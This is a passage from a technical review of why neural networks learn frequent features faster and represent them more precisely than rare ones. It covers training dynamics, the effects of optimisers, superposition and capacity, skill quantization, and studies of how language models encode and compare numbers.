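The error left on a rare feature depends on p multiplied by t, which is proportional to the number of times the feature has appeared in training if the learning rate and batch size are fixed. How well the network has learned the feature therefore depends on that count, and the smaller the feature's share of the training data, the further it lags behind common features. Longer training on the same mixture eventually removes the error, which would not happen if the features were competing for a limited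 resource.

Benjamin and colleagues also trained linear networks on more than 100,000 small patches of natural images. The networks learned the principal components in order of decreasing variance. Coarse patterns have more variance than fine ones in natural images, so the networks could detect steadily finer patterns as training progressed, much as visual acuity improves in infants and children.

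### Plateaus in deeper networks

With more than one layer, the delay takes a different form. Suppose the network multiplies its input by two matrices in turn, so that the fraction it reproduces is a product, w = ab. The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a. If both start near zero, neither can grow quickly until the other has grown. When a and b start out equal, the equation becomes

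dw/dt = 2λw(1 − w).

Its solution is an S-shaped curve that stays nearly flat for a long time, rises rapidly, and then gradually approaches its final value. Saxe and colleagues derived this curve for linear networks and showed that the time needed to learn a relationship is inversely proportional to its strength. In the reconstruction task, that strength is the variance. The formula also approximated the learning curves of a nonlinear network on the same problem, though they warned that this match probably depends on the problem.

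The table shows the percentage of error left on the two example features. The network with two matrices starts with w = 0.001 for both.

| Training time t | One matrix, common feature | One matrix, rare feature | Two matrices, common feature | Two matrices, rare feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.7% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 60 | 0.5% | 99.4% | 2.0% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 90.5% | under 0.1% | 99.9% |
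| 10,000 | under 0.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% | 99.3% |
| 50,000 | under 0.1% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 4.3% |

At time 10,000, the single matrix has learned almost two-thirds of the rare feature. The deeper network has learned less than 1 per cent of it, but will learn nearly all of it with further training.

### Frequent features that do not help

In a reconstruction task, copying any feature reduces the error, so a common feature is always useful. In classification, a common feature may not be useful. For example, a photograph's background might vary a great deal without helping to identify the object in front of it.

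In a linear network trained to predict labels, a feature's weight w grows at a rate proportional to c − λw, where c is the covariance between the feature and the labels and λ is the feature's variance. The weight stops growing when it reaches c/λ. If the feature is unrelated to the labels, c is zero and the final weight is zero however common the feature is, which limits the claim that networks learn whatever is frequent.

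Benjamin and colleagues argue that if two features are equally correlated with the labels, the network learns the one with more variance first. According to *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, though, when a deep linear network starts from small weights, the relationship between inputs and outputs sets the learning speed, and input variance affects only the final weights. This fits the equation above, because λw is negligible while w is small.

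Frequency matters even without a resource limit, because a rare feature adds little to the covariance between inputs and labels. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, analysed a classification problem in which each class has its own average input and all classes are equally noisy. The covariance between a class's typical input and its label is proportional to the class's share of the data, so a deep linear network should take about ten times as long to learn a class with a tenth as many examples as another.

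To separate the effects of frequency and usefulness, Benjamin and colleagues trained a three-layer nonlinear network to sort striped patterns into 60 bins by orientation. They varied how often each orientation appeared and how often they deleted its label. The network became more sensitive to orientations with more reliable labels when all orientations were equally common, and to more common orientations when all labels were reliable.

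In the key condition, common orientations had less reliable labels, so that the dataset contained the same total information about each label. The network still became more sensitive to the common orientations. Benjamin and colleagues concluded that gradient descent favours frequent features more than their information content justifies.

However, the experiment does not fully equalise what the network can gain from each orientation. The most common orientation was three times as frequent as the rarest. If the rarest keeps all its labels, equalising the information requires deleting only about 17 per cent of the most common orientation's labels. That leaves it with about 2.5 times as many labelled images, and therefore more chances to change the weights, because unlabelled images contribute nothing to the usual classification loss. The result shows that information does not reliably predict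 what gradient descent learns first, but not that gradient descent favours frequent features when they reduce the loss no more than rare ones do.

### How the optimiser changes the lag

Developers seldom train language models with plain gradient descent. For years the standard optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) has been Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. A weight whose gradients are consistently 1,000 times smaller than another's therefore moves at about the same speed, which could remove much of the disadvantage for rare features.

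Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, tested this on the language model GPT2-Small. They sorted the tokens it had to predict by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the text. The model made little or no progress on the rarest tokens when trained with stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, but it improved on every group when trained with Adam.

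The gap between gradient descent and Adam also appeared in image recognition, on an altered version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Half of the training data came from the ten original classes, with about 5,000 images each, and half from about 10,000 new classes with five images each. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam made progress on both. The gap appeared even when every step used the whole dataset, so it isn't caused by small random batches missing the rare classes.

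Kunstner and colleagues also proved this difference in a simplified problem where all the examples in a class are identical. Under gradient descent, the loss at training time t on a class that makes up a share π of the examples is proportional to 1/(πt), so a class 1,000 times rarer takes 1,000 times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, a simplified form of Adam that moves every weight by the same amount, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on π.

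Their results mainly concern how well a model fits its training data, although GPT2-Small behaved similarly on held-out text. Imbalance alone is not enough to slow gradient descent. If all the examples are nearly orthogonal (their inputs hardly overlap), gradient descent can fit rare and common classes equally fast. The advantage of sign descent also depends on the data. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) studied models that predict each word from the one before it. As the number of dimensions grew, sign descent scaled better than gradient descent if word frequencies followed Zipf's law, but worse if they fell off more steeply.

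Newer optimisers may help rare features further. Muon, introduced in 2024, treats a layer's gradient as a matrix, splits it into orthogonal directions and gives each direction the same size. Vasudeva and colleagues showed that in their linear classification problem, an idealised version of Muon learns all components at the same speed until each reaches its final value. They also trained image classifiers on data in which common classes had 20 times as many examples as rare ones. Muon was more accurate on the rare classes than both a normalised form of gradient descent and a sign-based method, especially early in training, and similarly accurate on the common ones.

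In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two optimisers for language models, Muon and Adam, on a task that required knowledge of common and rare items. Both did well on the common items, and Muon did better on the rare ones. They also proved that, in a one-layer model of memory, Muon learns all items evenly, while Adam can learn them very unevenly, depending on how the network represents its inputs. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) also found more even progress with Muon in a linear model, but left realistic deep networks to future work.

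A frequency bias that comes only from slow learning should therefore be weaker in a model trained with Adam or Muon than in one trained with plain gradient descent. But Henderson and Serences trained their networks with RMSProp, which also scales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, and the networks still favoured common orientations. One possible reason is that features inside a network share weights, so an optimiser that works weight by weight has a harder time enlarging the steps for rare features alone. In a model's last layer, each output token has its own weights, so Adam can enlarge the steps for a rare token without affecting the others.

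### Differences that remain once learning is complete

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether learning speed still matters when training lasts long enough for a network to master every feature. They trained small networks to output several independent features of an input and measured how much of the variance in the activations each feature explained.

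In one experiment, the network learned to output two easy features and two hard ones. One feature of each kind was present in 50 per cent of the data and the other in 10 per cent. The network output all four perfectly on new examples, but each rarer feature explained less of the variance in its last hidden layer than the common feature of equal difficulty.

Part of this difference follows from how it is measured. A feature present in half the inputs has a variance of 0.25, while one present in a tenth has a variance of 0.09. Even if both features moved the activations by the same distance when present, the rare one would explain only 36 per cent as much variance. The experiment therefore shows that a rare feature can be learned perfectly and still explain little of the variance, but it is weaker evidence that rare features move the activations a shorter distance.

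The experiments on learning order avoid this problem because all their features were equally common. The network learned an easy feature before a hard one, and the easy feature explained far more of the variance in its representations even after it had mastered both. The gap narrowed when Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, and disappeared when they also counted all the ways a network can represent a hard feature. Learning a feature earlier can thus have a lasting effect on a network's representations, and a feature's frequency is one reason the network might learn it earlier.

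This tendency has exceptions. ResNets learned colour faster than shape but represented shape more strongly in one set of images. Networks trained with Adam and dropout, which switches off random units, slightly favoured hard features by the end of training. *Representation biases* (2025), a follow-up to this work, reports that other researchers have seen similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

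Frequency can also change the best solution, in which case further training will not equalise the features. In Vasudeva and colleagues' classification problem, the final weight for a class with share p is μp/(μ²p + σ²), where μ is the strength of the class's typical input and σ² is the variance of the noise. With μ = 1 and σ² = 0.125, a class that makes up half the data ends with a weight of 0.80, and one that makes up 1 per cent ends with 0.07. For the rare class, most of the variation along its direction is noise, so a large weight would add more error on other inputs than it removed on inputs from that class. Gradient descent and the idealised Muon both reach this solution.

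A more severe effect can occur when a network has many rare classes. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) analysed the last layer of a network after long training, with limits on the size of its weights and activations. If all classes are equally common, the best solution spaces their directions as far apart as possible, at equal angles (120 degrees for three classes). If some classes are much rarer than others, the last layer's directions for the rare classes can merge, which the paper calls "minority collapse". The network then cannot tell those classes apart, though it may still distinguish them from the common ones. The analysis predicted this effect before experiments confirmed it. Longer training does not undo the collapse, because it is part of the best solution under those limits. It therefore resembles the budgeted codes of the previous section more than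 a delay in learning.

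## How networks fit more features than dimensions, and what rare features lose

A language model may have only a few thousand dimensions at each layer, but to predict text it needs to represent tens of thousands of words and far more names, facts and ideas. A rare feature may therefore be learned late and also have to compete with common ones for space. Networks ease this competition through superposition, representing more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, the error in reading one feature that comes from the others, and this error tends to be worst for rare features.

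### A toy network with too few dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied superposition in a very small network. Its input x is a list of n feature strengths. Each strength is zero with probability S, the feature's sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a smaller number m of activations, h, and then tries to reconstruct it:

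h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the average of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ sets how heavily errors in feature i count. Importance has the same role as the weights that defenders of efficient coding add to their objective.

Without the ReLU, the best such network gives each of the m most important features its own dimension and drops the rest. With the ReLU, it can keep more features if they are sparse. In one demonstration with five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were always present. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it kept all five as a pentagon.

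Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a smaller example to show why opposite directions work. Two features, each with strength 1 and present with probability p, share one dimension. If the network stores only the first, it makes an error whenever the second is present, so its average squared error is p. If it gives the features the directions +1 and −1, a ReLU can recover the first from positive activations and the second from negative ones. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel out and both are lost, so the error is 2p². For p = 0.01, sharing the dimension reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

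This code also works when one feature is much rarer than the other. Suppose one is present in 1 of 100 inputs and the other in 1 of 10,000. The ReLU readout explains 99 per cent of the rare feature's variance, because the common feature cancels it only 1 per cent of the time. A linear estimate explains just 1 per cent, because the common feature causes nearly all the variation along the shared dimension. As Shi and colleagues point out, a low score for a linear readout therefore doesn't show that the network fails to represent a feature. A probe with a threshold would do much better here, since only the rare feature makes the activation negative.

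### When a network drops a feature

These toy networks can drop a feature, represent it in space shared with other features, or give it its own dimension. Elhage and colleagues explain the outcome as a balance between the benefit of representing the feature and the interference that representing it causes.

The tradeoff is worse for rare features, because representing them brings little benefit but can cause frequent interference. A common feature with an overlapping direction can produce a false signal in the rare feature's readout whenever the common feature is present. A negative offset can remove small false signals, but it also weakens the true one.

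Elhage and colleagues tested how frequency affects the pentagon. They started with five equally important features, each present in 5 per cent of inputs, and changed the frequency of one. The other features' directions moved away from that feature's direction as it became more common, and closer as it became rarer. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed abruptly: the network dropped the rare feature and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs. In this arrangement, features interfere only when both members of a pair are present.

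The exact threshold probably applies only to this tiny network. Gradient descent did not easily move between the two arrangements, so Elhage and colleagues trained each network several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss. In a single training run, chance could determine whether the network represents a feature near the threshold.

### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, describe this competition as the division of a fixed budget. They define the capacity of feature i as

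Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes feature i itself. Capacity is the share of a dimension that a feature effectively has to itself. It is 1 if the feature's direction is at right angles to all others, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair, and 2/5 for each corner of a regular pentagon. The capacities of all features cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions, and the pentagon uses this budget fully, since 5 × 2/5 = 2.

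Capacity should go wherever the next unit reduces the loss most. At the optimum, extra capacity therefore reduces the loss at the same rate, λ, for every feature that shares space, as with slope and bits in efficient coding. A feature gets a whole dimension if extra capacity reduces the loss at a rate above λ all the way up to a capacity of 1, and it gets none if even the first small amount reduces the loss at a rate below λ. As total capacity grows, λ falls, like the water level in reverse water-filling, so a larger network has room for less valuable features.

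Scherlis and colleagues worked out the allocation for a network that squares its activations and adds them up to compute Σ vᵢxᵢ². The features are independent and scaled to a variance of 1, and vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The result depends on the features' kurtosis k, the average of xᵢ⁴, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for features that are usually zero. If k is above 3, the best capacity is

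Cᵢ = ((k − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2) / (k − 3),

with negative values set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. For example, if k = 23 and λ = 1, features with importances of 2, 0.5 and 0.05 get capacities of 1, 0.45 and 0. If k is 3 or less, every feature gets either a whole dimension or nothing. Superposition therefore requires sparse features in this model.

Scherlis and colleagues made all features equally sparse, but we can extend their formula to unequal frequencies. If features are equally strong when present and count equally in the target, a feature present in a share p of inputs has a variance proportional to p. Rescaling it to a variance of 1 makes its importance v proportional to p, while its kurtosis is proportional to 1/p. The capacity of a feature that shares space is then roughly proportional to p, so one present in 1 of 10,000 inputs gets about a hundredth of the capacity of one present in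 1 of 100. Ganguli and Simoncelli's information-maximising population also divides its neurons among stimuli in proportion to how often they occur.

In this extended model, rarity alone hardly ever causes the network to drop a feature. The network outputs a single sum, so an overlap between two features causes an error only when both are present, which seldom happens if one is rare. Elhage and colleagues' network has to reconstruct every feature separately, so a false signal for a rare feature counts as an error even when that feature is absent. How much a feature loses by being rare therefore depends on what the network must use it for.

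### Weak and strong superposition

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained versions of Elhage and colleagues' network on up to 10,240 features with unequal frequencies. They controlled the degree of superposition with weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks weights towards zero. Positive decay produced weak superposition, while a reversed version that pushed every direction towards a length of 1 produced strong superposition.

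Under weak superposition, the network represented roughly the m most frequent features well and ignored the rest. Its loss was close to the total frequency of the ignored features multiplied by 4/3, which is the average squared strength of a feature when present. If the frequencies of 1,000 features follow Zipf's law, a network that represents the 100 most frequent ignores 31 per cent of all feature occurrences, and one that represents the 200 most frequent still ignores 21 per cent.

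Under strong superposition, the network represented every feature, and the loss came mainly from overlaps. If n directions of length 1 share m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two must be at least

√((n − m) / (m(n − 1))),

which is close to 1/√m when n is much larger than m. The loss depends on squared overlaps, so it fell roughly in proportion to 1/m. Doubling the width halved the loss for a wide range of frequency distributions.

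Frequent features still tended to have directions longer than 1 and overlaps near the lower limit, while rarer features had slightly shorter directions and larger overlaps. In some of the networks, the rare features' average squared overlap was close to 1, so many of them had almost the same direction. About m²/2 features were well separated, which is about 8 million for a width of 4,096. Liu and colleagues caution that dividing features into two groups is a simplification, and that the space a feature gets may shrink continuously as its frequency falls.

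### How much noise overlaps cause

In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a typical overlap is 1/√4,096, or 1/64. If 100 other features are active at strength 1, each changes the readout of a given feature by about 1/64. Some raise it and others lower it, so they partly cancel. Their combined effect is typically √100 × 1/64, or about 0.16, compared with a signal of 1 from the feature itself. If all 100 pushed in the same direction, the error would be about 1.56, larger than the signal.

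*High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proved how much width is needed to avoid such errors. If directions are random and k features are active, a width proportional to k times the logarithm of the total number of features is enough to read them all accurately with high probability. A guarantee for every possible combination of k features needs a width that grows almost as k².

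Noise of 0.16 is a bigger problem for a rare feature than for a common one, because a rare feature is absent far more often than it is present, which leaves more chances for false alarms. The table shows how often an observer would miss a feature of strength 1 when 100 others are active. It assumes that the noise is normally distributed and that the observer sets the detection threshold so that false alarms are as frequent as the feature itself.

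| Typical overlap | Noise | Missed, feature in 1 of 100 inputs | Missed, feature in 1 of 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 0.16 | under 0.01% | 0.4% |
| 1/32 | 0.31 | 19% | 70% |

With typical overlaps, the observer can detect even the rare feature reliably. If the overlaps are twice as large, the observer still catches most occurrences of the common feature but misses most occurrences of the rare one. In Liu and colleagues' networks, the rare features also had larger overlaps, so the two disadvantages would add up. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports a related pattern in language models, which recall facts better when they are larger and when the topic appears more often.

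### Skills learned in order of frequency

Which skills a model learns may also depend on frequency. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model learns in all-or-nothing units called quanta, such as a fact or the ability to continue a sequence of numbers, and that it learns the most useful ones first. If every skill reduces the loss by the same amount each time it is used, the most useful skills are the ones used most often.

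"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that the k-th most common skill is useful in a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1). Once a model has learned the n most common skills, the loss that further skills could remove is proportional to n^−α. This would explain why the average loss of language models falls smoothly as a power of their size, even if they learn each skill abruptly.

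Either parameters or data can limit how many skills a model learns. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model ten times larger can learn ten times as many. If learning a skill takes at least τ examples, a model trained on D examples can learn only skills that appear in at least τ/D of them. A skill that is useful once in a billion tokens and takes 1,000 examples to learn would require a trillion tokens. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies this argument to models that train on the same text repeatedly, and counts only unique text because repetition adds no new rare skills.

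Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks of unequal frequency. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones included an odd number of ones. Networks with more units or more data learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. They tended to learn each subtask suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly.

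The evidence from language models is weaker. In the Pythia models, the loss fell with the number of parameters as a power law with an exponent of 0.083, so the theory predicts that skill frequencies follow a power law in rank with an exponent of −1.083. To check this, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that would change its weights in similar ways. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2. The loss on most individual tokens also fell at several model sizes rather than at one. This could mean that each prediction uses many skills, or that learning isn't discrete.

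An exponent as small as 0.083 would imply a very long tail of rare skills. If the power law held throughout, a model that had learned the million most common skills would still lack the relevant skill for about 30 per cent of predictions. Although rare skills would matter a great deal together, each would affect a model's average loss so little that the loss would be a poor guide to whether the model had learned it.

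Frequency is also unlikely to be the only influence on the order in which networks learn skills. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the theory for usually treating skills as independent. A rare skill that combines several common ones might be easy to learn, while a common skill might be learned only after its prerequisites. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites other accounts in which such dependencies, or competition between tasks, determine the order. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. Rare skills may therefore need less extra training than the quantization model implies.

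### Absent, or present with noise

Weak superposition and the quantization model predict that a small model lacks a rare concept entirely, and that a sufficiently large model represents it well. If the concept is absent, a better probe will not find it. Strong superposition predicts that even a small model represents the concept, but with interference that gradually shrinks as the model gets wider. With 100 other features active, increasing the width from 4,096 to 16,384 dimensions would reduce the interference from about 0.16 to 0.08.

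The theoretical model in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) has an intermediate outcome, in which the most important features are isolated in individual neurons and features beyond a certain rank remain mixed.

Both predictions could hold within one model, because storing a feature takes less space than computing with it. Shi and colleagues review a proof by Adler and Shavit that the number of sparse features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width m. But for certain families of tasks, a network with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute at most on the order of m²/log m new features. A model might therefore have a noisy direction for the name of a rare chemical but be unable to predict its reactions.

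Liu and colleagues tested which regime real models are in, using four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They measured the output layer, which has one direction for each token and compares it with the model's final activations to calculate the token's probability. Every token had a direction of non-zero length, although there were far more tokens than dimensions. The average squared overlap between directions was roughly 1/m, where m is the model's width. The width-dependent part of the loss fell as m^−0.91, close to the predicted m^−1. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models are in the strong regime.

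This is good evidence that the output layer does not simply drop rare tokens, but weaker evidence that the model represents them faithfully. Random directions would also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so this result does not show that training has arranged the tokens well. A token can also have a non-zero direction even if the model knows little about it, because the model needs a direction to give the token a low probability where it does not fit. Liu and colleagues suggest that this need may be one reason language models show strong superposition.

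The measurements provide even less evidence about rare concepts in the rest of the model. The number of tokens is below m²/2, so they could all be well separated even if a much larger set of concepts could not. The match between the predicted and measured loss is also only indirect evidence, because earlier layers contribute to the loss too, and Shi and colleagues note that measurements of the output layer do not show what drives the loss throughout the network. A concept such as deception has no direction of its own in the output layer, because it is not a token. If the model represents it, it does so in earlier layers, where researchers have no ready-made list of features whose directions they could compare.

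## Whether language models encode numbers as their frequency in text predicts

Researchers can use numbers to test whether language models represent common things more precisely than rare ones. This test is cleaner than one using a concept such as deception, because researchers can count how often each number appears in text, they know the correct order, and they can ask a model which of two numbers is larger. Small numbers are also far more common than large ones, so efficient coding makes a specific prediction about how a model should space them.

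### The prediction

If the frequency of a number n in text is proportional to 1/n, the code that maximises information has a slope proportional to 1/n, so it is logarithmic. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) derive this result for an idealised language model in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* A logarithmic code puts 10 as far from 20 as 100 is from 200. If the code is equally noisy everywhere, the smallest detectable difference grows in proportion to the number, so a system that needs a difference of 2 to tell numbers near 10 apart needs a difference of 20 near 100. This is Weber's law, which approximately describes how people judge many quantities. The constant ratio, here 0.2, is the Weber fraction.

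*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) estimated the prior from about six million occurrences of whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 in a public collection of web text. Frequency fell as n^−0.77, which is slower than 1/n. On this curve, 1 is about 200 times as common as 1,000, whereas under 1/n it would be 1,000 times as common.

Cacioli considers this close enough to 1/n to predict a logarithmic code, but the information-maximising code for this prior is proportional to n^0.23. Its Weber fraction at 1,000 is about a fifth of its value at 1. A code that minimises squared error on a scale of fixed length would be proportional to n^0.74, which is closer to linear.

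### The distances between 26 numbers

Cacioli's two main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Cacioli put each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five short sentences, averaged each layer's activations over the sentences, and measured the distance between the averages for every pair of numbers. Cacioli then checked whether these distances followed the differences between the numbers or between their logarithms. Cacioli also tested 19 durations, from a second to a year, and 14 distances, from a metre to 1,000 kilometres.

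Logarithms fitted the measured distances better than plain differences did in all 96 combinations of model, type of quantity and layer (the later 16 layers of each model). Their rank correlations with those distances ranged from 0.68 to 0.96. For numbers in Llama, the best layers had correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 with logarithms and 0.51 to 0.69 with plain differences. Logarithms also fitted better in a third model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. However, Cacioli counted only plain numbers in the web text, so there is no measured prior to compare with the results for time and distance.

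Larger numbers have more digits and often more tokens, which could produce a similar pattern. Cacioli found that, after allowing for digit count, the logarithm of a number accounted for 55 to 63 per cent of the variation in distances, while digit count accounted for 8 to 15 per cent. Restricting the analysis to single-token numbers barely changed the fit. Cacioli also tested 26 nouns about as common as the numbers, and the distances between them followed their meanings instead of their frequencies.

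The noun result suggests another explanation for the logarithmic spacing. 700 and 900 appear in similar contexts, so a model might place them close together even if they were as common as 7 and 9.

The spacing was also more compressed than the measured prior predicts. The best-fitting power of n was about 0.01, which is practically a logarithm, while the predicted power was 0.23. The method may explain part of this gap. Efficient coding predicts sensitivity, which depends on the distance between neighbouring numbers, but most of Cacioli's pairs were far apart. If numbers lie along a curved path, the straight-line distance between two distant numbers understates the length of the path between them.

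Cacioli did examine neighbouring numbers, but defined precision as the reciprocal of the distance between their representations and predicted that it would fall as numbers grew. A greater distance makes numbers easier to tell apart. A logarithmic code places evenly spaced numbers closer together as they grow, so this reciprocal should rise. It fell for Llama but not consistently for Mistral or Qwen, which is little evidence either way.

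### Linear, digit-by-digit and wave-like codes

Other researchers have found different codes in similar models, though one apparent conflict is mostly a matter of wording. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of a number, not the number itself. The probes succeeded, as they would if the code were logarithmic, but they were imprecise, coming within 1 per cent of the true number less than half the time.

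The method of analysis can also change the apparent spacing. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) reduced each model's activations to a single direction in two ways and measured how the gaps between successive powers of ten grew. On their scale, a logarithmic code would score 1, a linear code 10, and the n^0.23 code about 1.7. Six models scored between 0.54 and 1.33 along the direction in which activations varied most, but between 1.15 and 14.87 along the direction that best tracked the numbers.

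Levy and Geva (2024) pose a more serious challenge in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. They trained probes to place each digit on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The probes read every digit of a new number correctly about 91 per cent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B. Probes trained to read the whole number from one circle succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time.

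Llama's mistakes also suggested that it encodes numbers digit by digit. When asked which of two numbers below 1,000 was larger, it was wrong 6 per cent of the time if they differed only in the units digit and 8 per cent of the time if they differed only in the hundreds digit. Under Weber's law, 121 and 122 should be much harder to compare than 121 and 821.

A language model that encodes numbers by their digits need not represent rare numbers less precisely than common ones. The number 907 is rare in text, but its digits are common, so the model can represent it precisely by combining parts it has seen many times.

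Researchers have also found wave-like codes, in which activations rise and fall regularly as numbers increase. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that probes designed for such waves recovered numbers almost perfectly from the input layers of several models, although OLMo 2 32B did not fit the pattern. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues found similar waves in later layers. When a model got a calculation wrong, they shifted its activations towards the wave pattern for the right answer. In the best cases, this corrected 30 per cent of multiplication errors and 42 per cent of division errors, so the models can use this code.

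These codes could all exist in one model. Slow waves can track a number's size, while a wave that repeats every ten numbers tracks its last digit. Cacioli's distances mainly reflect the largest sources of variation, but a probe can detect a much smaller one. Cacioli's test also had little chance of finding a digit code, because every number above 10 except 15 was a multiple of ten. The test controlled for how many digits each number had, but not for which digits they were.

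Wu and colleagues showed that the choice of method can easily affect the answer to such questions. They audited 17 models from five families and found neurons that closely tracked number size in all of them. Selecting neurons by linear correlation with the number yielded only neurons whose responses rose or fell steadily. When they allowed for curved responses, they found neurons in every model that responded most to a particular number, though few or none of these were among the 30 best in the Qwen models. They did not retest Cacioli's distances. The shape of individual neurons' responses also doesn't settle whether the code is efficient, because the optimal populations in Ganguli and Simoncelli's theory have bell-shaped tuning curves.

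### When models have to compare quantities

Cacioli also asked the models to choose the larger of two quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama was right 78.5 per cent of the time. Its estimated Weber fraction was 0.20, within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but the 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral has the same kind of geometry as Llama and was right almost as often, but its accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the quantities than on their ratio, and its Weber fraction was 0.53.

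Even Llama resembles people only loosely. Its accuracy was 75 per cent when the quantities differed by 5 per cent, and rose only to 89 per cent when one was three times the other. Accuracy would rise more steeply if noise in a logarithmic code caused all the errors. For example, a system that scored 75 per cent when the quantities differed by 20 per cent would score about 57 per cent when they differed by 5 per cent and almost 100 per cent when one was three times the other. Many of Llama's errors therefore probably have another cause, such as misreading the expressions.

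Prompt format also affects these results. Mistral scored 50 per cent on plain digits in one format, which Cacioli attributed to a missing link between its representations and its answers. In another format, it scored above 97 per cent.

For time and distance, both models scored between 47 and 50 per cent, no better than guessing, despite their logarithmic geometry. However, these questions mixed units, so the models may have been able to compare durations but not convert between units. They represented equal amounts in different units less similarly than different amounts in the same unit. Cacioli's preregistered plan called for repeating the test with a single unit in this case, but Cacioli did not do so.

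Seven other models performed better in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026). They compared lengths and masses accurately when the amounts were far apart, but struggled when the amounts were close. The models seemed to weigh which number was larger against which unit was larger, rather than converting the amounts exactly. In close comparisons of metric lengths, these two cues explained 76 per cent of the variation in one model's preferences. Accuracy can therefore depend on the ratio between two quantities, as Weber's law predicts, even if the model doesn't place them on a common scale.

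Cacioli next altered activations along the direction that predicted the logarithm of a number. In Llama's layer 5, this changed the probability of an answer by an average of 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as changes along random directions. In layer 23, where the logarithmic geometry was clearest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random directions. The layers differed less in Mistral, where the effect was 2.9 times that of random directions in an early layer and 2.3 times in a late one. Cacioli fitted each direction to only 26 numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so many other directions would have fitted equally well. The late layers may use one of those directions, or a nonlinear code.

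A model can also fail to use information that a probe reads easily. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven small models to compare pairs such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Linear probes identified the larger number 94 to 99 per cent of the time, but the models' answers were right only 50 to 70 per cent of the time. The comparison favours the probes because they learned from many labelled pairs, while each model saw one example in its prompt. Further training on the task raised the models' average accuracy from 57 to 92 per cent.

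### Which part of the geometry matters

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad et al., 2026) traces how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finds the larger of two numbers. The model's activations for different numbers lie along a curve, but the comparison mostly uses their positions along a single direction. An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, copies the first number's value to the second number's token. There the two values lie along nearly perpendicular directions. A small group of neurons compares them, first within limited ranges and then across the whole range.

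To test this account, Hindupur and colleagues transferred activations from a prompt comparing 60 and 10 into one comparing 3 and 10. The model answered 3, because the transferred activations marked the first number as the larger. Changing two of the model's 3,584 dimensions was often enough to control its choice, so a small part of the geometry can control an answer, while more conspicuous parts do not. The main tests used two-digit numbers at least 10 apart, and the model may have other ways to make the comparison.

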